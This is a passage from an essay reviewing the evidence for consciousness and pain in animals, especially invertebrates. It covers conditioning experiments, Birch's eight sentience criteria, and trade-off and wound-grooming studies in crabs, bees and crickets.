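The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who later led the team behind the eight criteria, built a method on such comparisons. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) proposes the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that a cluster of mental abilities is easier to apply to a stimulus perceived consciously than to one perceived unconsciously, all else being equal. Under this hypothesis, each ability could still occur without consciousness. Birch compares the abilities to symptoms of a disease, none of which proves the diagnosis, although several together make it more likely.

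He offers the hypothesis as a compromise between applying a complete theory of human consciousness to animals and using no theory at all. The best-supported theories are based on people who can report their experiences, and they describe a fully working human brain, which no animal has. Nobody knows how much of it an animal could lack and still be conscious. Theories that require less have weaker evidence because they rely on people who cannot report, such as children born with most of the cortex missing. Doing without a theory, as Tye tries to, leaves no way to decide which differences between a person and a bee matter.

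Birch suggests that three abilities besides verbal report may belong to the cluster. One is rapid reversal learning, which means adapting quickly when a signal changes its meaning. In an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea, arrowheads appeared on a screen before a target, and people indicated which side the target was on. Masked and visible arrowheads both sped up responses on the side they pointed to. But when the experimenters reversed the relation between arrowheads and targets, only people who saw the arrowheads adapted within a block of 100 trials.

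Another candidate is learning that connects different senses, such as a smell with a shape, but the evidence for it is mixed. Watching a speaker's lips can change which syllable people hear, and this effect vanished when researchers kept people from being aware of the lips. A later experiment seemed to show that people can link sights and sounds without being aware of either, but Birch suspects that some participants heard the sounds without recognising them as words. The remaining candidate, trace conditioning, has the longest record of experiments.

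### Learning across a gap

If a puff of air repeatedly hits someone's eye shortly after a tone, the person starts to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, whereas in trace conditioning it has already stopped, so the learner has to connect the two across a silence. *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients* (Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of trace conditioning in which a 250-millisecond tone is followed by 500 milliseconds of silence and then the puff. A second tone is never followed by a puff, which lets the researchers check that people have learned which tone predicts it.

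Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, tested delay and trace conditioning while volunteers had something else to attend to, then asked whether they had noticed how the tones and puffs were related. People who had not noticed still learned in the delay version, but only those who had noticed learned in the trace version. Some groups had seven people or fewer, but the result was influential. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested using trace conditioning as a test of consciousness in creatures that cannot talk.

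Two other teams confirmed that unaware people fail at trace conditioning. The evidence is weaker for Clark and Squire's finding that delay conditioning can occur without awareness. In *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013), Lovibond lists six studies by other groups, three of them later than Clark and Squire's, in which people generally needed awareness for both kinds of conditioning. Lovibond's own experiment in that paper had 166 participants, who believed they were judging the loudness of spoken letters and tones. Some puffs came without a tone, which made the pattern harder to spot. Participants who noticed that the puff tended to follow the tone blinked more reliably at the tone, and the difference was about as large in delay conditioning as in trace conditioning. For 79 participants, Lovibond could also estimate when they began to expect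 the puff, because they pressed a button whenever they thought one was coming. Their blinking at the tone increased after that point.

Birch replies, correctly, that trace conditioning can still depend on consciousness if delay conditioning does too. But Lovibond's result creates another problem. Rabbits and guinea pigs can learn that a signal predicts a shock even without a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. If delay conditioning is linked to awareness in healthy people but also occurs in these animals, the link in people does not show that other creatures need awareness for the same task.

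These experiments also measured whether participants knew how the tones and puffs were related, while the facilitation hypothesis is about whether a stimulus is consciously experienced. The unaware participants heard the tones and felt the puffs, and they may have failed to learn because they were not paying attention. An animal could likewise have vivid experiences without noticing that one predicts another.

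Patients with severe brain injuries make the interpretation harder still. *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Bekinschtein, Shalom and colleagues, 2009) reports trace conditioning tests on patients who were awake but showed little or no sign of awareness. According to Live Science's *People in Vegetative State Can Learn*, 3 of the 22 patients did almost as well as healthy people, 7 showed some learning and 12 showed almost none. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn. Either trace conditioning does not need consciousness, or some of the patients were conscious without their doctors realising. Bekinschtein and colleagues favour the second explanation, and most of the patients who learned did later show some recovery, but they may have recovered because their brains were in better condition to begin with. It would be circular to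 use the test as evidence that these patients were conscious and their results as evidence that the test detects consciousness.

Sleeping people and guinea pigs without a cerebrum can also learn to link two stimuli separated by a gap in time. Mason and Lavery therefore reject trace conditioning in general as a sign of consciousness. They and Birch think a narrower version may still be a sign, in which the learner picks up the length of the gap and times its response to match. Honeybees can connect a smell with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but nobody has shown that they learn the length of the gap. Bumblebees can time intervals of 6, 12 or 36 seconds between two rewards, but that is a different task.

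### Learning what to do

In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on the learner's own action. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) reported that people can learn this way without seeing the cue. They flashed abstract symbols at 20 volunteers for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with masks before and after. The volunteers then chose between a safe response and a risky one, which won a pound, lost a pound or made no difference, depending on the hidden symbol. The volunteers could not tell whether two masked symbols were the same or different, scoring 48 per cent where guessing gives 50. Yet by the end they chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, and they won £7.50 on average.

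Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found unconscious learning, but only when people attended to where the symbol appeared. Other researchers could not reproduce it. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, preregistered a plan to repeat the 2008 experiment. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, found no unconscious learning in two experiments, one of which shortened the wait between symbol and outcome. By 2024, Skora's team reported that the original effect had failed to replicate in three of their publications.

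The clearest comparison comes from Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*. Volunteers had 70 trials to learn which of two symbols to approach and which to avoid, in return for tokens. The symbols were either visible or masked to keep people from consciously seeing them. After every trial, volunteers reported whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they were guessing, so that the researchers could discard masked trials on which someone had seen it. Performance was scored as d′ (d-prime), which is zero for someone who cannot tell the symbols apart. The 25 people in the analysis averaged 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. People also could not respond correctly to masked symbols that they had already learned in plain view. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of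 instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, trained 75 people until their responses were habitual, but masked symbols still did not trigger those responses.

The negative results now outweigh the positive ones, although most of them come from a single team. One of that team's experiments, reported in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022), is less informative than it looks, because people showed no clear learning even on trials where they noticed the symbol, as well as none on trials where they missed it. More generally, masking a picture disrupts the brain's processing of it as well as removing awareness, so people may fail to learn because the signal is weak. Testing the facilitation hypothesis requires everything except awareness to stay the same, and masking does not guarantee that.

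Even a perfect result of this kind would concern seeing, not suffering, because the researchers hid only the symbol and the volunteers always saw whether they had won or lost. Mason and Lavery point out that evidence about sentience requires hiding the reward or punishment itself. The few experiments that come close suggest that unfelt rewards can affect behaviour. Former opioid addicts, for instance, pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small to notice. But they already knew what the lever did, and nobody appears to have tested whether people can learn a new action from rewards or punishments they cannot feel.

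### Striking out what happens without feeling

Researchers can also rule out responses as evidence of feeling if they occur where there is presumably no experience. In an early example, Huxley's frogs still wiped acid off their skin with the nearest foot after their spinal cords were cut off from their brains. If someone held that leg down, the frog would eventually reach across with the other one. If feeling in a frog depends on its brain, the frog felt nothing, even though its movements looked like a purposeful attempt to deal with an irritation.

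Mason and Lavery apply this reasoning to the debate about pain in fish. They gathered experiments on plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, mammals and birds without a cerebrum, and people who were asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of the stimulus. They argue that anything these subjects can do is a "red herring" as a sign of sentience.

| Response that people take as a sign of pain | Where it occurs without presumed feeling |
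|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Single-celled paramecia jerk back from electric shocks; the limbs of cats, rats and people pull away after the spinal cord has been severed |
| Attention to a wound | Rats without a cerebrum cry out, turn to the injury and lick or bite it |
| Weaker reactions after a painkiller or anaesthetic | Morphine reduces tail withdrawal in rats with severed spinal cords; lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, makes mimosa leaves react less to a lit match |
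| Reactions that change with hunger | Rats without a cerebrum take in more sugar solution when short of food |
| Learning that a signal predicts harm | Isolated spinal cords, cats without a cerebrum and sleeping people |
| Adjusting a reflex to avoid harm | Rats with severed spinal cords learn to keep a leg raised to avoid shocks, and then learn faster with the other leg |

Much of the popular evidence for pain in fish fails this test. Mason and Lavery reject as evidence the rocking of injured trout, the calming effect of painkillers, and the avoidance of places where a fish has received shocks. They also reject a learned preference for places where a painkiller was available, because a fish could learn it just by associating the place with weaker nociceptive signals. In their view, combining such responses does not strengthen the case if each is as likely without feeling as with it.

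Mason and Lavery consider four kinds of evidence more promising: tasks that use working memory, learning arbitrary actions that are not adjusted reflexes, trained responses that let animals report their own state, and abilities such as remembering particular events. Rats have given reports of a kind in an experiment that trained them to press one lever when they were under a drug that causes anxiety and another when they were not. When these rats faced a cat without having been given the drug, they pressed the lever for the drug. But people can guess correctly about things they do not consciously perceive, so Mason and Lavery want such tests to demand high accuracy, penalise wrong answers and let the animal decline to answer.

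The list of what unfeeling subjects cannot do is less secure than the list of what they can do, because few researchers have tried to teach arbitrary actions to animals without a cerebrum, and apparently none have tried with isolated spinal cords. In one relevant experiment, rats without a cerebrum could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, while rats that had lost only the cortex could.

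The red herring argument is a better reason to reject these responses as proof of feeling than to give them no weight, because a response can occur without feeling and still be more common with it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of animals that feel pain tend their injuries, and 45 per cent of animals that feel nothing do too. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which is modest but useful evidence. Broad descriptions of a response can also hide important differences. Rats without a cerebrum lick a wound while the harmful stimulus lasts, then go back to grooming as if nothing had happened, whereas intact rats keep licking the injury and avoid the experimenter afterwards. So lasting attention to a wound may pass the test, even though attention to a wound in general does not.

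The argument also depends on the subjects feeling nothing. Mason and Lavery assume that mammals and birds need a cerebrum to be conscious. Most researchers accept this, but if the ones who dispute it are right, some of those rats were in pain. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that nobody can be certain.

### Survival circuits

Joseph LeDoux makes a similar case about fear. He studied how a rat's brain learns that a tone predicts a shock, in circuits that run through the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. When the tone sounds, the rat freezes and its blood pressure rises. LeDoux calls the systems behind such reactions survival circuits, and argues that they detect and respond to danger without producing the feeling of fear. In his view, felt fear arises separately, when networks in the cortex represent oneself as being in danger. A frightened person usually has both the reactions and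 the feeling, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. LeDoux concludes that freezing is not evidence that rats feel fear, but he does not conclude that they feel none. He and Richard Brown ask anyone who explains behaviour by conscious processes to rule out unconscious ones first.

Masking experiments give LeDoux's claim some support. Distressing pictures that people do not consciously see can make them startle more strongly at a sudden stimulus. In experiments by the psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues, people who had received shocks after masked pictures of snakes, spiders or angry faces came to sweat slightly in response to the pictures. Bekinschtein and colleagues report the objection that some of these people may have partly seen the pictures. The experiments also show only that people can react to a threat they are unaware of, not that they can react without any feeling. Someone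 who does not consciously see a snake may still feel uneasy without knowing why.

### Babies as a warning

A reflex can be only part of the explanation for a reaction, and doctors have made serious mistakes by forgetting this. Into the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, often after giving them a drug that paralysed their muscles. Many doctors dismissed babies' cries and struggles as reflexes and thought their brains were too immature for pain. They also feared, with some reason at the time, that anaesthetics might kill the babies. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received the opioid fentanyl during heart surgery had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than babies who did not, and practice changed over the following years.

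Much of the evidence in this section would be weak or missing for newborns. They cannot report anything, and withdrawal and crying both occur in animals without a cerebrum. The surgeons were right that such reactions do not prove pain, but they wrongly treated the lack of proof as evidence that the babies felt nothing, and acted on that conclusion. The case for pain in babies is still much stronger than the case for pain in crabs, because babies have human brains and grow into people who can say what hurts.

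### The eight criteria

Birch and colleagues tried to avoid both errors in the list they published in 2021, which draws on earlier lists of signs of pain. Criteria 1 to 4 concern the nervous system, and 5 to 8 concern behaviour.

| Criterion | What it should indicate |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | The animal can detect harmful stimuli |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Its brain can combine information about harm with other information |
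| 3. Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Signals about harm get beyond local reflexes |
| 4. Responses to harm that change with the animal's own signalling chemicals, or with painkillers, anaesthetics or similar drugs | The animal has an internal system that regulates its reaction to harm, as pain systems do |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | The brain weighs harm and benefit against each other on a common scale |
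| 6. Flexible self-protection | The animal keeps track of where on its body the injury is |
| 7. Associative learning about harm, beyond reacting more or less strongly to a repeated stimulus | Harm changes what the animal does later, in new situations |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured | The animal seeks relief from the state it is in |

Stress hormones and simple withdrawal are not on the list because both often occur without feeling. Stress hormones rise during surgery in patients under general anaesthesia, and they also rise in people enjoying hard exercise. They help the body cope with a demand, whether or not the demand feels bad. Simple withdrawal occurs even in paramecia, which have no neurons.

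No single criterion is meant to be sufficient, and several would also fail Mason and Lavery's test if they stood alone. Spinal cords receive signals from nociceptors, respond to morphine and learn about shocks, and Huxley's frog appeared to know where the acid was. Criterion 8 may fail too if a preference for a place counts towards it. But an isolated spinal cord has no integrative brain regions, and nobody has shown that it weighs a shock against a reward. How much confidence several criteria together should give depends on how one combines them.

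A year earlier, Birch himself had argued that existing lists of pain markers depend on an unstated theory about what pain is for, and that a checklist is weaker evidence than abilities shown to come and go together. The 2021 list is open to both objections. Its behavioural criteria make sense if pain exists to help an animal weigh its options, protect an injury and learn. That theory is plausible, but it does not come from experiments in which people did these things better when they felt a harm than when they did not.

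### From human brains to other brains

Theory also affects which human abilities researchers look for. Supporters of global workspace theory look for attention and working memory. LeDoux, who thinks that a conscious state requires the brain to represent that state, will want evidence of something closer to self-knowledge. The facilitation hypothesis is compatible with both theories, but not with the view that consciousness has no effect on thinking, or that its only effect is to let people report what they perceive. Birch finds these last two views implausible, although someone who thinks consciousness only enables reports could attribute many of his markers to attention.

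Evidence from people is harder to apply to animals with very different brains. Bekinschtein and colleagues compare conditioning to wings, which evolved separately in insects, birds and bats and work differently in each. A sea slug can do trace conditioning with a few neurons, while a rabbit needs the hippocampus, the cerebellum and part of the frontal cortex. If people need consciousness to link a tone to a later puff of air, that may be because of how human brains make the link.

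Birch proposes testing for the effects of awareness in the animals themselves. Researchers would mask a stimulus from a bee and see whether the bee lost the whole cluster of abilities at once while keeping simpler ones, such as delay conditioning. If it did, this would suggest both that the mask had worked and that the abilities depended on something like conscious perception. In an experiment resembling part of this plan, flashing lights disrupted learning in mice when there was a gap between a tone and a shock, but not when the shock followed immediately. Keeping people's working memory busy disrupts their learning in a similar way. But both methods interfere with attention, which may not be the same as removing awareness.

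Bees show some of the abilities that such experiments would need. They learn in fewer than 100 trials when two colours swap meanings. Bumblebees that have learned to find sugar at a circular pattern of scent later prefer visible circular patterns. When Birch reviewed the evidence in 2020, nobody had tested whether masking affects these abilities, and he took no side on whether bees are conscious. A positive result would be hard to explain as separate reflexes, but it would leave open whether a central system that holds and combines information must be conscious in an animal whose brain evolved separately from ours. It would also concern the perception of colours and scents, so a bee could pass every test without feeling pain.

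## Weighing harm against reward and tending an injury

Two of the eight criteria concern how an animal responds to harm. A motivational trade-off is a choice in which the animal weighs a harm against a benefit, so that changing either changes what it does. Flexible self-protection is guarding, rubbing or grooming an injured part of the body in a way that is not a fixed reflex. Much of the recent case for pain in crabs and insects depends on these two criteria, and most of the evidence comes from a fairly small number of experiments.

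### What a reflex predicts

A pure reflex depends only on the stimulus. If leaving a shelter were a reflex response to electric shock, an animal would leave at the same voltage whether the shelter was good or bad. If the animal uses its central nervous system to weigh the shock against the value of the shelter, it should put up with more shock to keep a better one. Experimenters therefore hold the harm constant, or raise it in fixed steps, and vary what the animal would lose by escaping. They also need to check that the better shelter does not let less current through.

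Such an experiment can separate weighing from reflexes, but getting from weighing to feeling takes a further argument. The usual one comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment by Balasko and Cabanac in which thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The rats drank a little more with each increase in the warmth of the tunnel or the sweetness of the drink, in a pattern smooth enough for the researchers to predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination. Cabanac argued that rats compare things as different as cold and sweetness by how good or bad each one feels, so that feeling works as a common currency.

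Animals make some trade-offs without weighing the options, because evolution has given them a rule to follow. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in hosts such as caterpillars, and have to time their move from one patch of hosts to another. Brown and Birch report that some species leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met. On average this rule comes close to the best timing, and a wasp can follow it without feeling that a patch is good or bad.

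### Hermit crabs in electrified shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells, which protect their soft abdomens, and they hardly ever abandon one shell without another to move into. Appel and Elwood wired shells so that they could shock the crab inside. Some crabs had flat periwinkle shells, which the species prefers, and others had grey top shells. The shocks lasted a second, came every two seconds and grew stronger each time. Most crabs eventually got out. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reports that they left the preferred shells at an average of 17.7 volts and the others at 14.99 volts.

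The crabs also flinched before they left their shells, and Elwood notes in the history of crustacean pain research that the type of shell did not affect the voltage at which they first flinched. This is a useful control because it suggests that both kinds of shell delivered the shock about equally well. It also shows what a reflex looks like in the same animal under the same shocks, since shell quality affected evacuation but not flinching.

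In a companion experiment, Elwood and Appel gave crabs ten shocks of a constant 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Far fewer crabs left their shells, but again more left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones. Some that left attacked the empty shell as if another crab were in it. Twenty seconds after the last shock, the researchers offered a new shell to the crabs that had stayed. Shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked ones, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. A withdrawal reflex cannot explain this, since the shocks had already stopped.

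Magee and Elwood varied the danger outside the shell instead of the shell itself. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), they raised the shock by a volt every 10 seconds, up to 25 volts, in water with or without an added smell. With no added smell, 95 per cent of the crabs left their shells, compared with 80 per cent when the water smelled of a harmless animal and 41 per cent when it smelled of a predator.

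The crabs appear to weigh the shock against the risk of being eaten, but two details make this less clear. First, a high concentration of the harmless smell also kept crabs in their shells, which Elwood's shelter review does not mention, so perhaps any strong smell makes a crab stay put. Second, the crabs that left did so at about the same voltage whatever they could smell. If the predator's smell had made every crab more reluctant to leave, those that left should have done so at higher voltages, as the crabs in good shells did. The result fits better with the smell making some crabs stay in their shells and not affecting the others. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by matching the smells for strength and testing several concentrations of each.

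The shell-quality result is cleaner. The simplest mechanism that could produce it without any feeling is a comparison between two signals, one that grows with the voltage and favours leaving, and one that depends on the shell and favours staying. The crab leaves when the first exceeds the second. A researcher could rule out a hard-wired comparison by making a shell's value depend on an arbitrary cue that the crab had to learn, such as a colour previously paired with safety. If the crab then tolerated stronger shocks in shells of that colour, the comparison would have to include memory.

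### What the shelter experiments add

Elwood's review also covers experiments in which the shelter stays in place. Shore crabs put in a bright tank go straight to a dark shelter and remain there. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood put crabs in a dim or very bright tank and gave them no shock, a 6-volt shock or a 12-volt shock each time they entered the shelter. Over 20 trials, the shocked crabs became less willing to enter, especially after 12 volts, and crabs in the bright tank were more willing than those in the dim one. Some pushed against the walls of the tank, as if looking for another way out of the light, before they went back to the shelter.

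Elwood points out that a hermit crab deciding whether to leave its shell is being shocked at that moment, whereas a shore crab deciding whether to enter a shelter can rely only on the effects of earlier shocks. The trade-off appeared only in the shore crabs' decisions about entering. Six crabs came out of the shelter after a shock, all in the 12-volt group, which was too few to tell whether the brightness outside affected them.

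Shelter experiments also show how shocks might change a crab's later behaviour without the crab weighing harm against reward. *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli* describes an experiment in which Magee and Elwood put shore crabs alternately beside a shelter where they received repeated shocks and one where they received none. By the fifth visit to the dangerous shelter, 72 per cent of the crabs came out of it, and no crab ever left the safe one. But the crabs were as reluctant to enter the safe shelter as the dangerous one. Magee and Elwood acknowledge that the results would also fit sensitisation, in which repeated harm makes an animal react more strongly in general. Sensitisation combined with a dislike of light could also explain the pattern in the bright and dim tanks.

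Crayfish and small crustaceans called amphipods spent more time in dark places after researchers shocked them in the open. This is evidence against the explanation that shocks simply make crustaceans avoid the dark, because they should then avoid it wherever they are shocked. Taken together with the studies of shocks inside shelters, these results suggest that a shock seems to drive crustaceans out of the particular shelter where they received it, but into any shelter they can find if they received it elsewhere.

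Elwood concludes that reflexes cannot explain these findings, which seems right for the results taken together. But Elwood is a co-author of every hermit crab and shore crab shock experiment in the review, so independent repetition would help. Also, nobody has shown how electric shock acts on the crustacean nervous system. In fruit flies, signals from shock and from harmful heat travel along separate pathways before they converge, so one cannot assume that a shock resembles an injury.

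### Bumblebees and heated feeders

The bumblebee experiment used heat, which bees can encounter in nature, and was designed to involve memory. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 foragers from eight colonies, one at a time. Each bee could visit four feeders. Two always held a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. Each pair had its own colour. Every bee first made five to ten foraging trips with all the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the pair that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C and let the bee forage again.

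When all four feeders held the same sugar solution, bees took half their feeds from the two heatable feeders when these were cool, and 30 per cent when they were hot. The heat was therefore aversive enough to change where they fed. But when the hot feeders held a rich solution and the alternative was weak, bees went on using the hot feeders. Bees with a sweeter alternative fed from it more, whether the richer feeders were cool or hot, but the shift was steeper when they were hot. This difference in steepness is the statistical evidence for a trade-off between heat and sugar, though it comes from 32 bees and only narrowly passes the conventional threshold for significance (P = 0.039).

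The colours help to rule out an explanation that involves no weighing in the brain. Sugar on a bee's mouthparts might directly dampen its response to heat, with stronger syrup dampening it more. The trade-off would then depend on tasting the sugar and feeling the heat at the same time. A bee that chooses by colour has to compare sweetness and heat from memory, in its brain, before it meets either. Bees cannot detect the strength of unscented sugar solution without tasting it. They landed on a feeder without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last, which suggests that they had learned to use the colours or positions instead of sampling.

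This evidence is indirect because the main measure counted feeds, and a feeding bee had already landed and could sense the heat. Brown and Birch describe a more direct follow-up, though it tested only 10 bees. The feeders were empty during the test, and the bees' choices of where to land still followed the same pattern.

### How an animal could weigh without feeling

Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. Four involve feeling. The animal might deliberate consciously about its feelings, several feelings might compete directly, one might capture its attention and crowd out the rest, or feelings might have shaped its habits in the past without being present when it chooses. The other three work without feeling. Unconscious states might suppress one another, an unconscious reward signal might train habits, or the animal might follow a fixed rule that evolved, like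 the wasp's.

The simplest explanation of the bees' choices that doesn't involve feeling is a trained habit. Each visit to a colour adjusts a stored value, upwards for sugar and downwards for heat, and the bee flies to the colour with the higher value. Experimenters could test this by teaching a bee in another box that the rich syrup now tastes bitter, then showing it the colours again with the feeders empty. A bee relying on stored values would keep choosing the old colour at first, while a bee that remembered what each colour led to would switch at once. Psychologists use this kind of test to tell habits from planning in rats. An immediate switch would rule out the simple habit but leave open whether the planning was felt.

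The most serious challenge to the marker is that even the nematode *C. elegans* meets a simple version of it. A worm is more likely to cross a harmful barrier when food on the far side smells stronger, and in some cases three neurons are enough to explain its decision. Brown and Birch do not think this settles whether worms feel anything. They conclude that a trade-off is better evidence when the animal combines many kinds of information and seems to represent its surroundings, as hermit crabs do when they assess a shell by sight, touch and memory. This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the sophistication of whatever produces the trade-off rather than on the trade-off itself.

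There is also a gap in the human evidence. The facilitation hypothesis would support the trade-off test if people weighed harms against benefits better when conscious of them. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has investigated this. Masking can keep people from consciously seeing a picture, but researchers have no reliable way of giving a person an unfelt pain to compare with a felt one.

Some of what people report about pain does not favour Cabanac. Brown, in a commentary on a review of decapod sentience, doubts that even humans have a common currency of feeling, and suggests that pain makes trade-offs harder by capturing attention. Experiments support part of this. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter they saw two letters ago, and it leads them to take more risks and overvalue immediate relief. Someone in severe pain may be less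 able than usual to weigh anything else. A smooth, well-judged trade-off might therefore indicate mild pain or no pain, and it is not obvious which.

Brown and Birch reply that feelings may push an animal towards an option without any careful thought, and that invertebrates may have no other way of deciding. They suggest experiments to test this. If harm captures a bee's attention, a bee on a hot surface should do worse at a demanding task. If present pain counts for more than remembered pain, a bee should need more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to choose a hot feeder from memory. Either result would narrow down the mechanism, though it wouldn't prove that bees feel. The experiments so far support about as much as Brown and Birch claim, which is that the trade-offs in hermit crabs and bees are some evidence of sentience but far from conclusive.

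### A hot probe on one antenna

People who bump a toe usually grab it and rub it. Touch can reduce pain even without an injury. In a study of an illusion that makes harmless warmth and coolness feel painfully hot, people felt less pain when they touched their own hand. Until recently, nobody had measured whether insects do anything similar. As late as 2017, *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted that there were no reports of bees persistently grooming an injured part of the body. There were scattered descriptions of similar behavior in other insects, such as moth caterpillars touching a pinched spot with their mouthparts, but these observations had no controls.

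*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled experiment. The researchers held each of 82 bumblebees still with a sponge. They touched one antenna for five seconds with a soldering iron, which was heated to 65 °C for 30 bees and unheated for 28. The other 24 were handled the same way but not touched with the iron. The researchers filmed each bee for 25 minutes, and four people who did not know which treatment each bee had received timed how long its legs moved over each antenna.

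| Treatment | Touched antenna, first 2 minutes | Other antenna, first 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Heated probe (30 bees) | 6.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Unheated probe (28 bees) | 1.19 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| No probe (24 bees) | – | 0.57 seconds (average of both antennae) |

In the first two minutes, bees groomed a heated antenna for more than five times as long as one touched with a cold probe. Grooming time varied a great deal between bees. In a separate comparison with untouched bees, the paper gives a lower average of 2.85 seconds for the heated antenna, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

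Over the full 25 minutes, heat made no detectable difference to how long the bees groomed. They spent about 18 seconds grooming the antenna the probe had touched and about 2 seconds grooming the other, whether the probe had been hot or cold. Gibbons and colleagues also analysed several shorter periods, and after they corrected for the number of tests, only the first two minutes showed a reliable effect of heat. They had reason to examine the early minutes, because grooming in other invertebrates peaks soon after the harm. Still, much of the bees' grooming was a response to being touched, and heat increased it only briefly.

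### Crickets

A stronger experiment followed in 2026. For *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, Manzi and colleagues gave every cricket all the treatments, so each animal served as its own control. This removes the differences between individuals that made the bee results so variable. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, they tested 80 adult crickets, half of them female, with a probe at 65 °C, an unheated probe and no probe, in random order. They filmed each cricket for ten minutes after every treatment, and the observers who scored the films did not know which treatment the cricket had received.

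Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the antenna after the hot probe as after the cold one, and they groomed it for roughly four times as long as when there had been no probe. After a cold touch or no touch, they groomed both antennae about equally. Neither the animal's sex nor a more stressful environment changed the result. ScienceAlert quotes two of the researchers, Thomas White and Kate Lynch, as saying that the grooming was high at first and then "tapered gradually over minutes". They compare this to rubbing a burned hand as the sting fades. But a signal from damaged tissue that faded over the same few minutes would produce the same pattern whether or not the cricket felt anything.

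*Assessing antennal grooming as a flexible self-protective behaviour in two-spotted crickets*, a poster by Taylor (2025), reports similar work on another species. Taylor used a probe at 70 °C and tested each cricket four times over two days. Both sexes groomed the heated antenna in longer bouts, but only females also groomed it more often. Researchers have now found the same basic result in one species of bee and two of cricket, although details such as the effect of sex vary.

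### Prawns, crabs and a failed replication

Research on crustaceans goes back further and is more disputed. In 2008 Barr and colleagues brushed one antenna of glass prawns with acetic acid or caustic soda. The prawns groomed the treated antenna and rubbed it against the side of the tank. Two years later Puri and Faulkes tried similar treatments on two species of shrimp and one of crayfish, and found no increase in grooming or rubbing.

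Elwood, one of Barr's co-authors, replies that the later study was too small and used the wrong statistical tests. Each of its analyses included 17 to 24 animals, compared with 144 in the original. Elwood also suggests that the hydrochloric acid Puri and Faulkes used may be less irritating than acetic acid. The objection about sample size is fair, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The difference in acids explains less, because Puri and Faulkes also saw no effect with caustic soda. Species may also differ in how they respond to these chemicals.

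Critics led by Diggles complained that nobody had replicated the prawn result. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* partly answers them by reporting a similar result for caustic soda on the eyestalks of the same species. Experiments on crabs add evidence of other protective behavior. When researchers injected formalin, an irritant, into one claw of an Asian shore crab, the crab rubbed the claw, held it against its shell and used it less for walking. One in five shed the claw, while none of the control crabs did. Edible crabs that had lost a claw guarded the wound.

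This variety matters because "flexible" is the hardest part of the marker to establish. The bees and crickets treated a heated antenna with the same leg movements that insects routinely use to clean their antennae, which shows that they located the harm but not that they adapted their response to it. A crab that rubs a claw, rests it and finally drops it has several ways of dealing with one injury.

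### Grooming without feeling

The simplest explanation for the antenna results that does not involve feeling is that irritation triggers and prolongs a grooming reflex. Insects do have reflexes of this general kind. A genetics study, *A MOPD II-associated Pericentrin variant disrupts PACT domain dimerization*, uses one as a routine test of touch. The researchers cut off a fly's head, wait 10 to 20 hours and then bend a bristle on its body. The fly lifts a leg to groom. A headless fly presumably feels nothing, and bending the bristle does not harm it.

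Gibbons and colleagues argue that the bees' behaviour must involve the brain, since the nerve from the antenna runs straight into it. This is true, but a response that involves the brain can still be a reflex. Nerves from the head have their reflex circuits in the brain, just as nerves from the leg have theirs further down. When something touches a person's eye, the signal passes through the brainstem and the eyelid closes, even in some patients in a coma.

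They also doubt that animals without a working brain can aim their movements at the exact site of harm, and they note that the old experiments on frogs and dogs had no controls or measurements. But if Huxley's frogs were wiping off the acid by reflex, a reflex can be well aimed and somewhat flexible.

Recording from the nerve of a heated antenna while the bee groomed would help to show whether the grooming is a reflex. A reflex could explain grooming that stopped when the harm signal stopped, but if the grooming went on long afterwards, something in the brain must be keeping track of the injury, as seems to happen in intact rats. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that the signal in their bees may have lasted about two minutes, which would favour a reflex, but nobody has measured it.

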